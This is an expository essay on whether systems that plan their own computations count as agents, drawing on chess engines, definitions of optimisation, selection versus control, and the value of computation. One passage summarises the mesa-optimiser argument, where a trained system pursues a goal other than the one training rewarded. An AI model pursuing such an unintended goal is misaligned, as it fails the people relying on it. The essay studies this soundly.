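# Agency and optimisation: whether a system that plans its own computations is an agent

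## The question and the cases that test it

An agent is, roughly, a system that selects actions for their expected effect on a goal. People fit this description and stones don't, but computer programs are harder to classify, especially those that plan. Planning programs compare possible courses of action before giving an answer, and some also select which comparisons to run and when to stop. Whether this makes a system an agent is a question for both artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, and the answer depends partly on what the word "agent" is being used for.

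A chess program with ten minutes left on its clock cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. A typical position allows around thirty legal moves, and each of those allows around thirty replies, so two moves by each side make some 810,000 lines. The program has to choose which lines to examine more closely, which to drop, and when to stop and play. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) explains that classical programs explore in a fixed order down to a depth limit, which often wastes effort on lines that are unpromising or whose outcome is easy to foresee. With the same amount of computing, a program chooses better moves if it concentrates on lines whose outcome could help it decide.

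A chess engine must also decide how to divide its time between moves, and real engines do this with arithmetic. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, calculates how long to search without assessing which move is good. *PR1195*, a design note for its time manager, gives two aims: to use up all the time by the end of the game, and to have a tree of the same size behind every move. Suppose that ten minutes remain, that the program estimates forty moves to go, and that it examines 20,000 positions a second (the note's starting guess). It can then examine 12 million new positions over the rest of the game, or 300,000 a move. About half of the old tree usually stays useful after the opponent replies, so the target for the whole tree is twice that figure, 600,000. The search needs fifteen more seconds if 300,000 positions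 carry over from the previous move, or thirty if none do. The time manager raises these figures to about 21 and 43 seconds, because a separate rule often cuts the search short, and it never gives more than 30% of the remaining time to one move.

Human players also ration their thinking. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* recounts that Robert Hyatt, in the first publication on time management in computer games, observed that grandmasters play standard openings quickly, think longest just after leaving the opening, and speed up towards the end. It also reports his suggestion that a program search longer when its favoured move turns out to lose material. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined how players ration their thinking in more than 12 million online games. For each position, they measured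 the benefit of thinking as the improvement from the move an engine picks after a very shallow search to the one it picks after a deep search. Players took longer where the benefit was larger, and stronger players' thinking time tracked the benefit more closely. The theory behind the study requires only that people behave roughly as if they had weighed the benefits of thinking against its drawbacks, whether or not they do so consciously.

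### The vocabulary

The chess program's goal is to win. More exactly, it ranks outcomes by some measure, and a win ranks highest. Its actions are its moves, since these change the position the opponent faces. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, however the system arrives at that action. The rule can be a short list of instructions or a neural network with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers.

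A world model is a representation inside the system that predicts how its environment will respond. In chess much of this comes free, because the rules fix exactly what each move does to the board and only the opponent's reply is uncertain. A program with such a model can plan: it can predict the consequences of possible actions and choose by those predictions. Search is the usual way of doing so. The program generates candidate lines and scores them against the goal. But planning need not involve search. Abram Demski, whose essay *Selection vs Control* is one of the main attempts to sort out these notions, suggests that a guided missile may track its target with a simple model and compute its course from explicit formulae, without comparing any alternatives. (Optimisation is a broader notion than either, and a more contested one.)

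A system's object-level choices are its choices of outputs or actions in the world, such as the chess program's choice of a move. Its metalevel choices are about which computations to run and when to stop, such as whether to examine a queen sacrifice for another ten seconds. Hay and colleagues use the terms this way, but some of the literature shifts them by one step. In Cox and Raja's manifesto *Metareasoning*, actions occupy a "ground level", and the "object level" is the reasoning that controls them. A reader who moves between the two usages can easily mistake a claim about reasoning for a claim about action.

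"Choose" and "decide" are the usual technical verbs for all this. Using them does not imply that anything in the program deliberates, and neither does Leela's division of seconds by moves.

### Three questions that run together

Someone who asks whether a planning system is an agent may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether planning, meaning predicting the consequences of possible actions and picking the best, is enough to make a system an agent. Many people are somewhat inclined to say yes. The essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* records the intuition that a system which searches inside a model "looks less like a thermostat and more like an agent", but counters that both kinds of system steer parts of the world into a smaller set of states. The intuition is also weaker when nobody acts on the plan, as when a program works out the best route to the airport for a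 person who then stays at home.

Standard definitions disagree on the separate question of whether agency requires planning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This doesn't require planning, so a thermostat qualifies. Two definitions from 2024 include planning among the things an agent does. Another, from 2023, requires actions, not specified in advance, that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, but it doesn't specify how the system must arrive at them. Philosophers are similarly divided. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe one view on which an agent acts from intentions grounded in beliefs and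 desires, and another on which even catching a falling object by reflex is a genuine exercise of agency.

The last question is whether a system that chooses its own computations is an agent towards the world or only towards its own workings. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) presents a model in which one policy chooses from two lists of actions. An environment action changes the outside situation and may earn a reward. A thought action earns no reward and changes only an internal state, which may then lead to a better environment action later. It is easy to imagine a similar system with thought actions but almost no environment actions, which selects one thought after another, hands over a result, and stops.

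Demski gives a reason to take seriously the idea that something acts within a system that plans its own computations. A clever search procedure uses what it has found so far to choose its next candidate, and each evaluation uses up processing power that it cannot recover. In that respect it resembles a missile steering towards a target, except that its target is a good answer and it steers through the search. It does not follow that the procedure aims at anything outside the search.

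An ordinary chess program does not help separate these questions. It plans, plays moves against an opponent, and manages its own search, so it counts as an agent whichever of the three defines agency. The established terminology does not help either. The abstract of Nicholas Hay's thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, begins from the premise that "intelligent agents perform computations to help them decide how to act". This is a reasonable way to set up an engineering problem, but it assumes that the system is an agent.

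### Five test cases

It helps to look at systems that have some of these features and lack others. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page, lists more than a dozen properties that different notions of agency depend on, including whether the system has an explicit model of the world and how well it keeps working when its surroundings change. It also lists some twenty examples to apply them to, from bottle caps to humans. Five cases are enough to distinguish the three questions.

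A thermostat acts without planning. It turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He meant this partly as a provocation. He thought the ascription was legitimate, but that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat.

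A route finder that only displays routes is nearly the opposite case. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a 2012 critique in which Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave this example. As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The user then follows it, changes the settings, or ignores it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool rather than an agent, and this distinction started a long debate about safety.

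The chess program with tree search plans and also acts, at least within the game, but whether it acts depends on how people use it. Karnofsky names a chess engine, Rybka, among the programs that people can run as tools. When someone uses an engine to go over a lost game, it runs the same search as in a match, but it shows the best move on a screen and a human decides whether to play it.

Another case is a chess network that chooses each move in one forward pass, running the position once through a fixed series of layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one such network, BT4, from the Leela project. Its policy network has fifteen layers and plays at grandmaster level without tree search. In a small trial, it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. It never chooses how much computation to use, since a trivial recapture and a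 deep sacrifice both get the same fifteen layers. We cannot tell just by watching it play whether anything that deserves to be called planning happens inside those layers.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes better-known networks trained on the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. The strongest reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, also grandmaster level, without explicit search. It is a less clear example, though, because it compares alternatives one step deep, running once for every legal move and playing the move with the highest score. Only a variant trained to copy Stockfish's preferred move chooses in a single pass.

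The fifth case is a language model that determines how long to reason. Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When Anthropic introduced this feature in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), users switched it on or off and developers could set a "thinking budget". Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a later arrangement in which the model determines, for each request, whether to reason first and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question immediately but reason at length about a hard debugging task. Developers can still adjust an effort setting, which changes how readily the model reasons but doesn't guarantee a particular amount, and set an absolute cap on total output. The model can also reason between calls to outside tools, so its choice of computations may lead to a paragraph of text or a changed file. This case raises the third question most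 directly when no tools are attached, because the model still selects its computations but its only output is an answer.

### Why people ask

Whether a system that plans its own computations is an agent matters because people use the word "agent" for different practical purposes.

One use is prediction. McCarthy pointed out that even with a complete listing of a program, its state at a given moment is usually hidden, and a full simulation might run "a billion times too slow". Crediting the program with a few beliefs and goals can then be the quickest way to predict what it will do or find out why it has gone wrong. For this purpose, the machinery hardly matters as long as the predictions are right.

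Responsibility requires more than having a goal. A thermostat may have a goal in McCarthy's sense, but nobody holds it responsible for a cold house. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out to software engineers that agency in philosophy and ethics involves intentional action and causation by an agent's mental states, which is very different from what "agentic" means in a product description. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, as an attorney acts for a client. Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework describes agents by their capacity for some independent planning and action, but acknowledges that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent", as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore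 Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

People who assess the risks of AI have a further reason to ask whether a system is an agent. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, describes an agent in its page *Optimization* as a special type of optimisation process. It holds that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about changes. Regulators have more practical concerns, such as how closely someone needs to watch a given system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes agency, the capacity to act intentionally, from autonomy, the extent to which a system is designed to run without user involvement. A program that runs large volumes of calculations unsupervised in the background can have a great deal of autonomy but very little agency. A system that can modify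 its surroundings through tools but seeks approval before each step has much more agency than autonomy, and it calls for a different kind of oversight.

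## Optimisation, search and control

Dovetail describes an agent as a special type of optimisation process, but this description is only as clear as the word "optimisation", which has no agreed formal definition. Dovetail concedes this on its wiki page *Defining optimization*, adding that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. Researchers test for it in different ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, compares an outcome with what chance would have produced. Alex Flint asks whether a physical system keeps heading for the same few states when something disturbs it. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues look for a search running inside the system. A growing tree passes Flint's test but fails Hubinger's, and some programs that search do badly on Flint's. An argument that a system optimises because it searches, and is an agent because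 it optimises, can therefore shift to a different property at each step.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky set out his measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worst to best, and an estimate of how probable each would be if nothing were optimising. Take the outcome that actually occurred and add up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high. If they come to p, the optimisation power in bits is

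log₂(1/p)

An outcome is worth one bit of optimisation if chance would do at least as well half the time, and each further bit halves that probability. Landing in the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes is worth 10 bits, because halving 1 ten times gives 1/1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 2 bits because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good.

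How much a system optimises depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose a route finder picks the fastest of 1,024 routes to the airport. The choice among routes is 10 bits of optimisation. If the user then stays at home, the choice doesn't affect where they end up, so it counts as zero bits when the outcome is the user's location.

A measure of optimisation depends just as much on its baseline. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replied that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The taco scores far more bits in the desert, although the person's abilities are the same. The reader thought that finding the right baseline was essentially the whole problem. This seems fair, because to say how improbable a taco is in the desert, we must already know what makes some things harder to get than others.

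Luck can also produce a high score. Someone who correctly guesses ten coin tosses has achieved a 10-bit outcome, but nobody would credit them with 10 bits of skill. One remedy is to score an action by the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Guessing all ten tosses succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average and otherwise scores zero, so its average score is about 0.01 bits.

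A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes seems more impressive when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Numerical utilities would capture this difference, but they have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure should not change when someone doubles every utility or adds a constant to them all. Measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome solves that problem, but the result then changes whenever someone adds a terrible outcome to the list, even one with no chance of happening.

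The ranking of outcomes also needs a justification, because any string of thirty coin tosses is a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky replies that attributing a preference to a system must improve our predictions by more than enough to offset the added complexity of the assumption. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well without attributing a preference to the coin.

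In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued against using this kind of comparison as a test for optimisation. Under such a test, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be with the system absent or behaving at random. A bottle cap would pass, because without it the water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill, but the cap isn't optimising anything. It is a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Filan, who credits Demski with the example, admitted that it did not refute Yudkowsky's account, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap than one that involves optimisation. He thought his own liver was a better case. It is a complicated organ, and without it he would die and stop earning money, but it is not optimising his bank balance.

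Filan later found the opposite failure. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), he imagines playing Go and choosing his moves carefully to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. If Filan vanished, Shin would take over and Filan's side would be more likely to win, so the test does not count Filan as optimising for a win, though he plainly is.

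Filan wanted a definition that refers to the system's internal algorithm, so that someone could tell whether a program optimises by reading its source code, without running it. Flint took the opposite approach to the same puzzles.

### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint considers a whole physical system, such as builders together with their bricks, without singling out a part that does the optimising. He calls it an optimising system if it tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way.

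His opening example is a program that computes the square root of two by finding the number x that minimises (x² − 2)², which is smallest when x² is 2. The program starts with an estimate, say 1, calculates the function's slope there, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. There the slope is about −3.98, so the estimate rises to about 1.008. The program repeats this until the slope is practically zero and the estimate is 1.41421.

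If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate while the program is running, the program takes its next step from the new number and converges on the root again, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin has edges, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. With his step size, a small negative number leads to the negative root, −1.41421. An estimate of exactly zero stops the program at once, because the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit. These limits are consistent with his definition, since Flint holds that every basin is finite.

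A ball in a valley is also an optimising system. The valley is the basin, its low points are the targets, and the ball will still roll down to one of them if someone pushes it. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit rather than returning to the old one.

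Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, gravity can't move the ball past it, but the robot can lift the ball over. The system with the robot is therefore more robust in Flint's sense, because it can still reach its target after more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. But flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees.

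He describes systems by two further properties. Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on, as we easily can with the robot and the ball. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target and leave it an optimising system. Flipping a sign in the robot's code would make it try to put the ball on the highest point instead, but no microscopic change to the valley would make the ball roll uphill.

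A tree is very robust. It goes on growing towards its full size if someone strips its leaves, cuts off a branch or moves the soil around it, and Flint expects it to sprout a new trunk even if someone cuts it off at the base. But it has no duality, meaning that no part of it does the optimising while the rest is optimised. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of this one. DNA is a more promising candidate for the optimiser, although every cell has its own copy and the copies do nothing without the machinery of the cell and the tree. This makes a tree hard to retarget, since changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

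Flint treats goal-directed agents as only a subset of optimising systems because a system can optimise without containing an agent. On the usual view, an agent is a distinct thing that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. The robot fits this description, but the tree reaches its targets without containing such a thing. Flint relates this to the work of Eric Drexler, who has argued that most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents. A network that identifies faces in photographs, for instance, is an AI system but not an optimising system. Flint also suggests that retargetability may bring us close to the notion of an agent, since we can direct a retargetable system towards goals of our own.

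In a critical review published beneath the essay, the reviewer objects that Flint never explains how agents differ from other optimising systems. The reviewer proposes that "agency = optimization + learning": an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a rolling ball depends on the valley it is in. The reviewer also asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, since a tree is not an AI. Flint's square-root program comes closest because nobody would call it an agent, though few people would call it AI either.

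Flint can readily answer Filan's examples. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because the water starts inside and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target, and a molecule moved outside shows no tendency to return. The liver is part of a person, and a person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, because people get round all sorts of obstacles to earn it. But Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimising, which he compares to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The question of whether a given thing is an optimiser may therefore have no answer.

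This is a problem for anyone who wants to know about the planner inside a chess engine. Flint's definition lets us say that the engine, the board and a weaker opponent together tend towards positions in which the engine has won, but not whether the tree search is responsible. It also includes systems that nobody finds impressive. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts this, counting anything with an attractor as an optimiser and adding that the more interesting optimisers are the ones we call agents. This is consistent, but it means we have to use "agent" to make the distinction that people had hoped to make with "optimiser".

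### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal algorithm. The system must search through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. A planning algorithm qualifies because it searches through plans. The procedure that trains a neural network also qualifies, because it searches through possible settings of the network's adjustable numbers. The trained network may or may not qualify. An ordinary image classifier does not, but a network could in principle learn to run its own planning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*).

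On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap is a product of optimisation, because a designer searched for a shape that would hold water in, but it is not an optimiser, because no search runs inside it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

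Even a system that does search can pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Suppose that training rewards a program for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and that every door happens to be red. Training might produce a program that heads for doors or one that heads for red things. Both would perform equally well in training, but they would go to different places in a maze with a blue door and some red furniture.

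We can still ask what objective a system's behaviour appears to serve, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective. But arguably everything has one, since even a brick perfectly achieves the objective of doing whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues expect the behavioural objective to be more informative for a system that searches, because such a system picks its outputs by how well they score. Their argument assumes that search gives a system a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

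Raymond Douglas uses a different criterion in *Optimisation* (2026). When something is very good at achieving an outcome, either predictions about how to achieve it guide the behaviour, or some process has selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome. A hacker works out how to get into a secure system, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the drug kills those that aren't. Douglas argues that behaviour guided by predictions tends to keep working in new circumstances, while behaviour that comes only from selection often fails. Some readers doubted that the distinction is so clear. Douglas classes the training of neural networks as selection, but it usually adjusts a single network step by step rather than discarding the failures from a population.

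The definition in terms of internal search can be hard to apply even when the source code is available. Flint's square-root program tries one number after another and improves on each, which looks like search. One line of its code computes the objective, (x² − 2)², but no other line uses the result. The program uses only the objective's slope to choose the next number, so deleting that line would not change the answer. It is therefore unclear whether the program "explicitly represents" what it optimises.

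The reverse case is a program that goes once through a long list of routes and records the best so far. It searches for routes that score well on an explicit objective, so it is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' standard. But if someone overwrites the record with an impossibly short travel time, no later route can beat it and the program returns nonsense. Because it cannot recover from this disturbance, it is at best a weak optimising system by Flint's standard. A tree is an excellent one by the same standard, even though it does no search.

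In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski doubts that "search" is a useful boundary. Many methods fall between checking every possibility and looking up the answer in a stored table, because they use the structure of a problem to do less checking, or none. Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fence and wants the largest rectangular field. One program might try every width to the nearest centimetre, about two thousand in all. Another might use calculus on the formula for the area and get 10 metres directly. Only the first program searches, but both give the same answer. Demski thinks equally effective systems are equally worrying, whatever algorithm they run. He also considers a different criterion, which is whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to find an answer. This criterion would treat the two programs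 alike.

### Selection and control

Demski had already made a broader complaint in *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues. He argued that people use "optimisation" for two different things, which he calls selection and control, and that the definition in terms of internal search covers only selection.

His model of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method for hard search problems. The algorithm constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries again with a variation. Early on it sometimes accepts a worse candidate, which keeps it from getting stuck. It can try any candidate, and its earlier attempts do not change how good the next one is. Bad candidates only use up computing time, since only the final output matters.

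The corresponding example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect heat and its fins steer, and it must turn the sensor readings into the right fin movements. Each turn affects which turns are possible later, and the missile cannot go back to try a different path.

Optimisation power is much easier to measure for the annealing program than for the missile. The program has an explicit set of candidates and an explicit score, so anyone can compare its final choice with a random one. The missile's alternatives are flights that never took place, so the number of bits depends on which of them we count and what we assume an unguided flight would have looked like.

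A chess program combines selection and control. During a game it is a controller, since every move changes the position and can't be taken back. But it finds each move by selection, examining many continuations without changing the real board. Demski describes putting a search inside a controller as the best way we know to build powerful controllers. (A clever search can also contain something like a controller.) A controller with a search inside it seems clearly agent-like to him, but he suspects that controllers become agent-like at some earlier stage. A plant, which he compares to a very complex thermostat, achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, though nothing in it seems to represent a target.

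Demski then considered three criteria for distinguishing selection from control and found a problem with each. The first was the quality of the feedback, since annealing fully evaluates every candidate, while the missile's outcome is known too late to use. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and a chess program's search is still selection even though it relies on rough estimates of how good a position is. The second was that in control, earlier choices change the value of later ones. The counterexample is a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, which Demski counts as control. Pulling one lever doesn't affect the other machines, but the gambler wins or loses on every pull and so has to weigh trying a new machine against staying with a good one. This suggested the third criterion, whether only the end result matters or every step does. Demski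 liked this one best, but it seems to classify evolution by natural selection as control, and he regards evolution as an obvious case of selection.

He ended by suspecting that "selection" and "control" describe kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Someone who wants to know how a chess engine will do against a human opponent looks at it from outside, as a controller, while someone who wants to improve its tree search looks inside and sees selection. An engineer can even treat a thermostat as a selection problem by listing its possible settings and calculating which is best, though the thermostat itself does neither.

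If Demski is right, "this system performs selection" may describe the analyst's approach as much as the machine. That seems too pessimistic for clear cases, such as a game-playing program, where anyone with the source code can check whether it scores thousands of positions before it moves. The problem is more serious for a trained network, because nobody wrote its inner workings and the analyst has to decide what would count as a candidate or a score.

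John Wentworth, another agency researcher, thinks the important difference is where the options are. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, he imagines looking through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. With a balance scale, we can take the rocks one at a time, discard any that outweigh the reference, and keep each new rock that outweighs the best so far. We can also weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first is a search in the territory, because it compares the rocks themselves, and the second is a search in a map, because it compares a record of their weights.

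The spreadsheet takes more work to make, but we can make it before we know the question and reuse it for other questions. It also adds new sources of error, because the scale may drift or we may lose track of which rock is which. This distinction classifies some cases differently from Demski's. Evolution tries out real organisms, so it belongs with the thermostat and not with annealing. One reader objected, correctly, that a spreadsheet is physical too, so every map is part of the territory. But sorting the spreadsheet does not move any rocks, and that is the difference that matters for planning, because a plan is a result obtained on a map.

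How much does a controller need to know about its surroundings? A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains, gives a partial answer. It concerns controllers that make the state of something less uncertain. A controller is "blind" if its actions have no statistical connection with the state it starts from. Earplugs are blind in this sense: they muffle whatever comes. Noise-cancelling headphones listen to the incoming sound and produce its inverse. The theorem is

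ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

Here ΔH is the uncertainty that the controller removes, ΔH(blind) is the most that any blind controller could remove, and I is the information that the controller's action carries about the initial state, all measured in bits. A controller that removes three more bits of uncertainty than any blind controller could must be using at least three bits of information about the initial state.

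A guessing game shows how information can help a player make an outcome more predictable. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player aims to make the output as predictable as possible. The computer's pick has 5 bits of uncertainty, and the best blind strategy only reduces the output's uncertainty to 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first two digits can reduce it to about 4.6, and one who sees all five can match the string every time, leaving no uncertainty. But information only helps if the player uses it well. A player who sees all five digits and always enters the opposite ones will never match, so the uncertainty stays at 5 bits.

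The theorem shows that control beyond a certain strength requires sensing, but not that it requires planning, so it establishes less about agency than it might appear to. Even a thermostat has a statistical connection with the state of the room, and that connection falls well short of a world model.

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo asks which of Demski's two processes, selection and control, contains the other. He proposes, in an idea he calls inchoate, that we think of a goal as a model of how someone wants the world to be, instead of a score for every possible world. An architect with a cathedral in mind can keep working towards it without knowing how to grade all the other cathedrals. This resembles control, and Ngo thinks it describes people best when they are already close to their goal. A chief executive can keep a company on a steady upward course, but a high school student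 who hopes to become a chief executive is too far away to steer and first has to select a plan. Selection then sets the direction, and control follows it. Ngo suggests that the outermost loop is another control process, which supplies the standard the student needs for choosing between plans. In his account, people continually adjust their lives to maintain a picture of themselves as, say, good or successful, and they select the plans that fit the picture.

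A reader replied that the student's choice was control from the start, because the student will have only one career. An example of selection would be a dancer who learns half a dozen dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks the best. The reply uses the stricter reading of Demski's terms. Yet the student can compare imagined careers before committing to one, as a chess program compares lines before it moves, so Ngo's description also fits. The case supports Demski's suspicion about kinds of analysis.

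One proposal from these debates defines an agent as both a searcher and a controller, something that uses an internal search to accomplish a task outside itself. Under this definition, a chess program is an agent when it plays a match. It is not an agent when it analyses a finished game, because it searches without controlling anything, and the same is true of a route finder that only displays routes. The thermostat is not an agent either, because it controls without searching. Demski worried that this definition might be too restrictive. It excludes a missile that steers by formula, however reliably it hits its target, but would include the same missile if it used a search to produce exactly the same flight.

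## How a system chooses which computations to run

Neither Leela's time manager nor a classical program that explores in a fixed order estimates how much any particular computation would help. A more ambitious approach is to treat each computation as a choice, weigh its benefit against the computing resources it would use, and run it only if the benefit is worth it.

This approach borrows from the theory of gathering evidence. A company deciding whether to drill for oil can pay for a survey first, but the survey is worth its price only if the result might change the decision. Hay and colleagues credit J. E. Matheson with noting in 1968 that the same reasoning applies to computation. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good also distinguished Type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of working out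 what to do, from Type I rationality, which does not.

Several AI researchers developed the idea in the 1980s. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) illustrates it with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. An automated assistant must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, going without one may lead to a cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator may keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. The assistant calculates this probability from a large network of medical facts, and the longer it calculates, the more precise its estimate becomes. But more calculation helps only if it could move the estimate across the threshold, and a patient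 who needs treatment goes without it in the meantime. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the expected loss from the extra computing. Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to search in the board game Othello.

In simple cases, a formula gives the best time to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a computation whose answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly, so that after t seconds it is worth 1 − e^(−kt). If each second of delay costs c, the best time to stop is when the answer is improving at exactly the rate c:

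t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the system should think for 9.16 seconds, and the answer's value minus the penalty for delay is then 0.23. If the penalty per second doubles, the system should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value drops to 0.02.

This formula is enough when a system has only one computation to run and the rate at which the answer will improve is known, but a chess program has to choose among thousands of computations whose results cannot be known in advance.

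### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues state this harder choice in a general form. A system has several options, each with an unknown utility (a number for how good the result would be), and it can run computations that provide evidence about those utilities. At each point it either runs another computation, which subtracts an amount c from its score, or stops and takes the option with the highest expected utility given the results so far. Stopping adds that expected utility to its score.

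Formally, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices under uncertainty. Such a model specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In the metalevel version, a state is a list of the results of computations so far, and an action is either a further computation or stopping. Nothing on the chessboard changes until the program stops and moves. A metalevel policy is a rule that gives a computation, or the instruction to stop, for each state. Its value is

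V = E[max_i μ_i − cN]

Here N is the number of computations the system runs before stopping, μ_i is the expected utility of option i when it stops, and E is the average over all the ways the computations might turn out. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from running it, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. The full calculation of this value assumes the system will continue as well as possible afterwards, so it includes the gains and losses from any later computations. The myopic calculation assumes the system will stop immediately afterwards. A system using the full calculation should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value.

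Leaving aside the resources it uses, no computation can be expected to make the decision worse, because the system could always ignore the result. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves this for the myopic value and shows that the amount a computation reveals is a poor guide to its worth. Suppose a program has to say how a fair coin has landed and whether a machine has a fault, which is 10% likely. A mistake about the coin means a loss of 1, and a mistake about the fault means a loss of 100. Checking the coin provides 1 bit of information, while checking for the fault provides only about 0.47 bits, because the likely answer is no. But without checking, the program expects to lose 0.5 on the coin and 10 on the fault, so checking for the fault is worth twenty times as much. Tuisov proves that this ratio can be as large as we like. However, when there is a limit to how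 much a mistake can lose, a computation that reveals very little about the matter can't have a high myopic value.

Tuisov's theory applies only where computations have no effect beyond the time and other resources they use and their influence on the final decision. This covers a chess program computing between moves, but not a system whose computations directly change the outside world or one that acts while still deliberating.

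### A worked example

One of Hay and colleagues' simplest problems has two options. The first is worth 0.5 for certain. The second is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its unknown success rate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The program can simulate the second option any number of times. Each simulation succeeds at the same unknown rate and subtracts c from the program's final payoff. After s successes in n simulations, the expected success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

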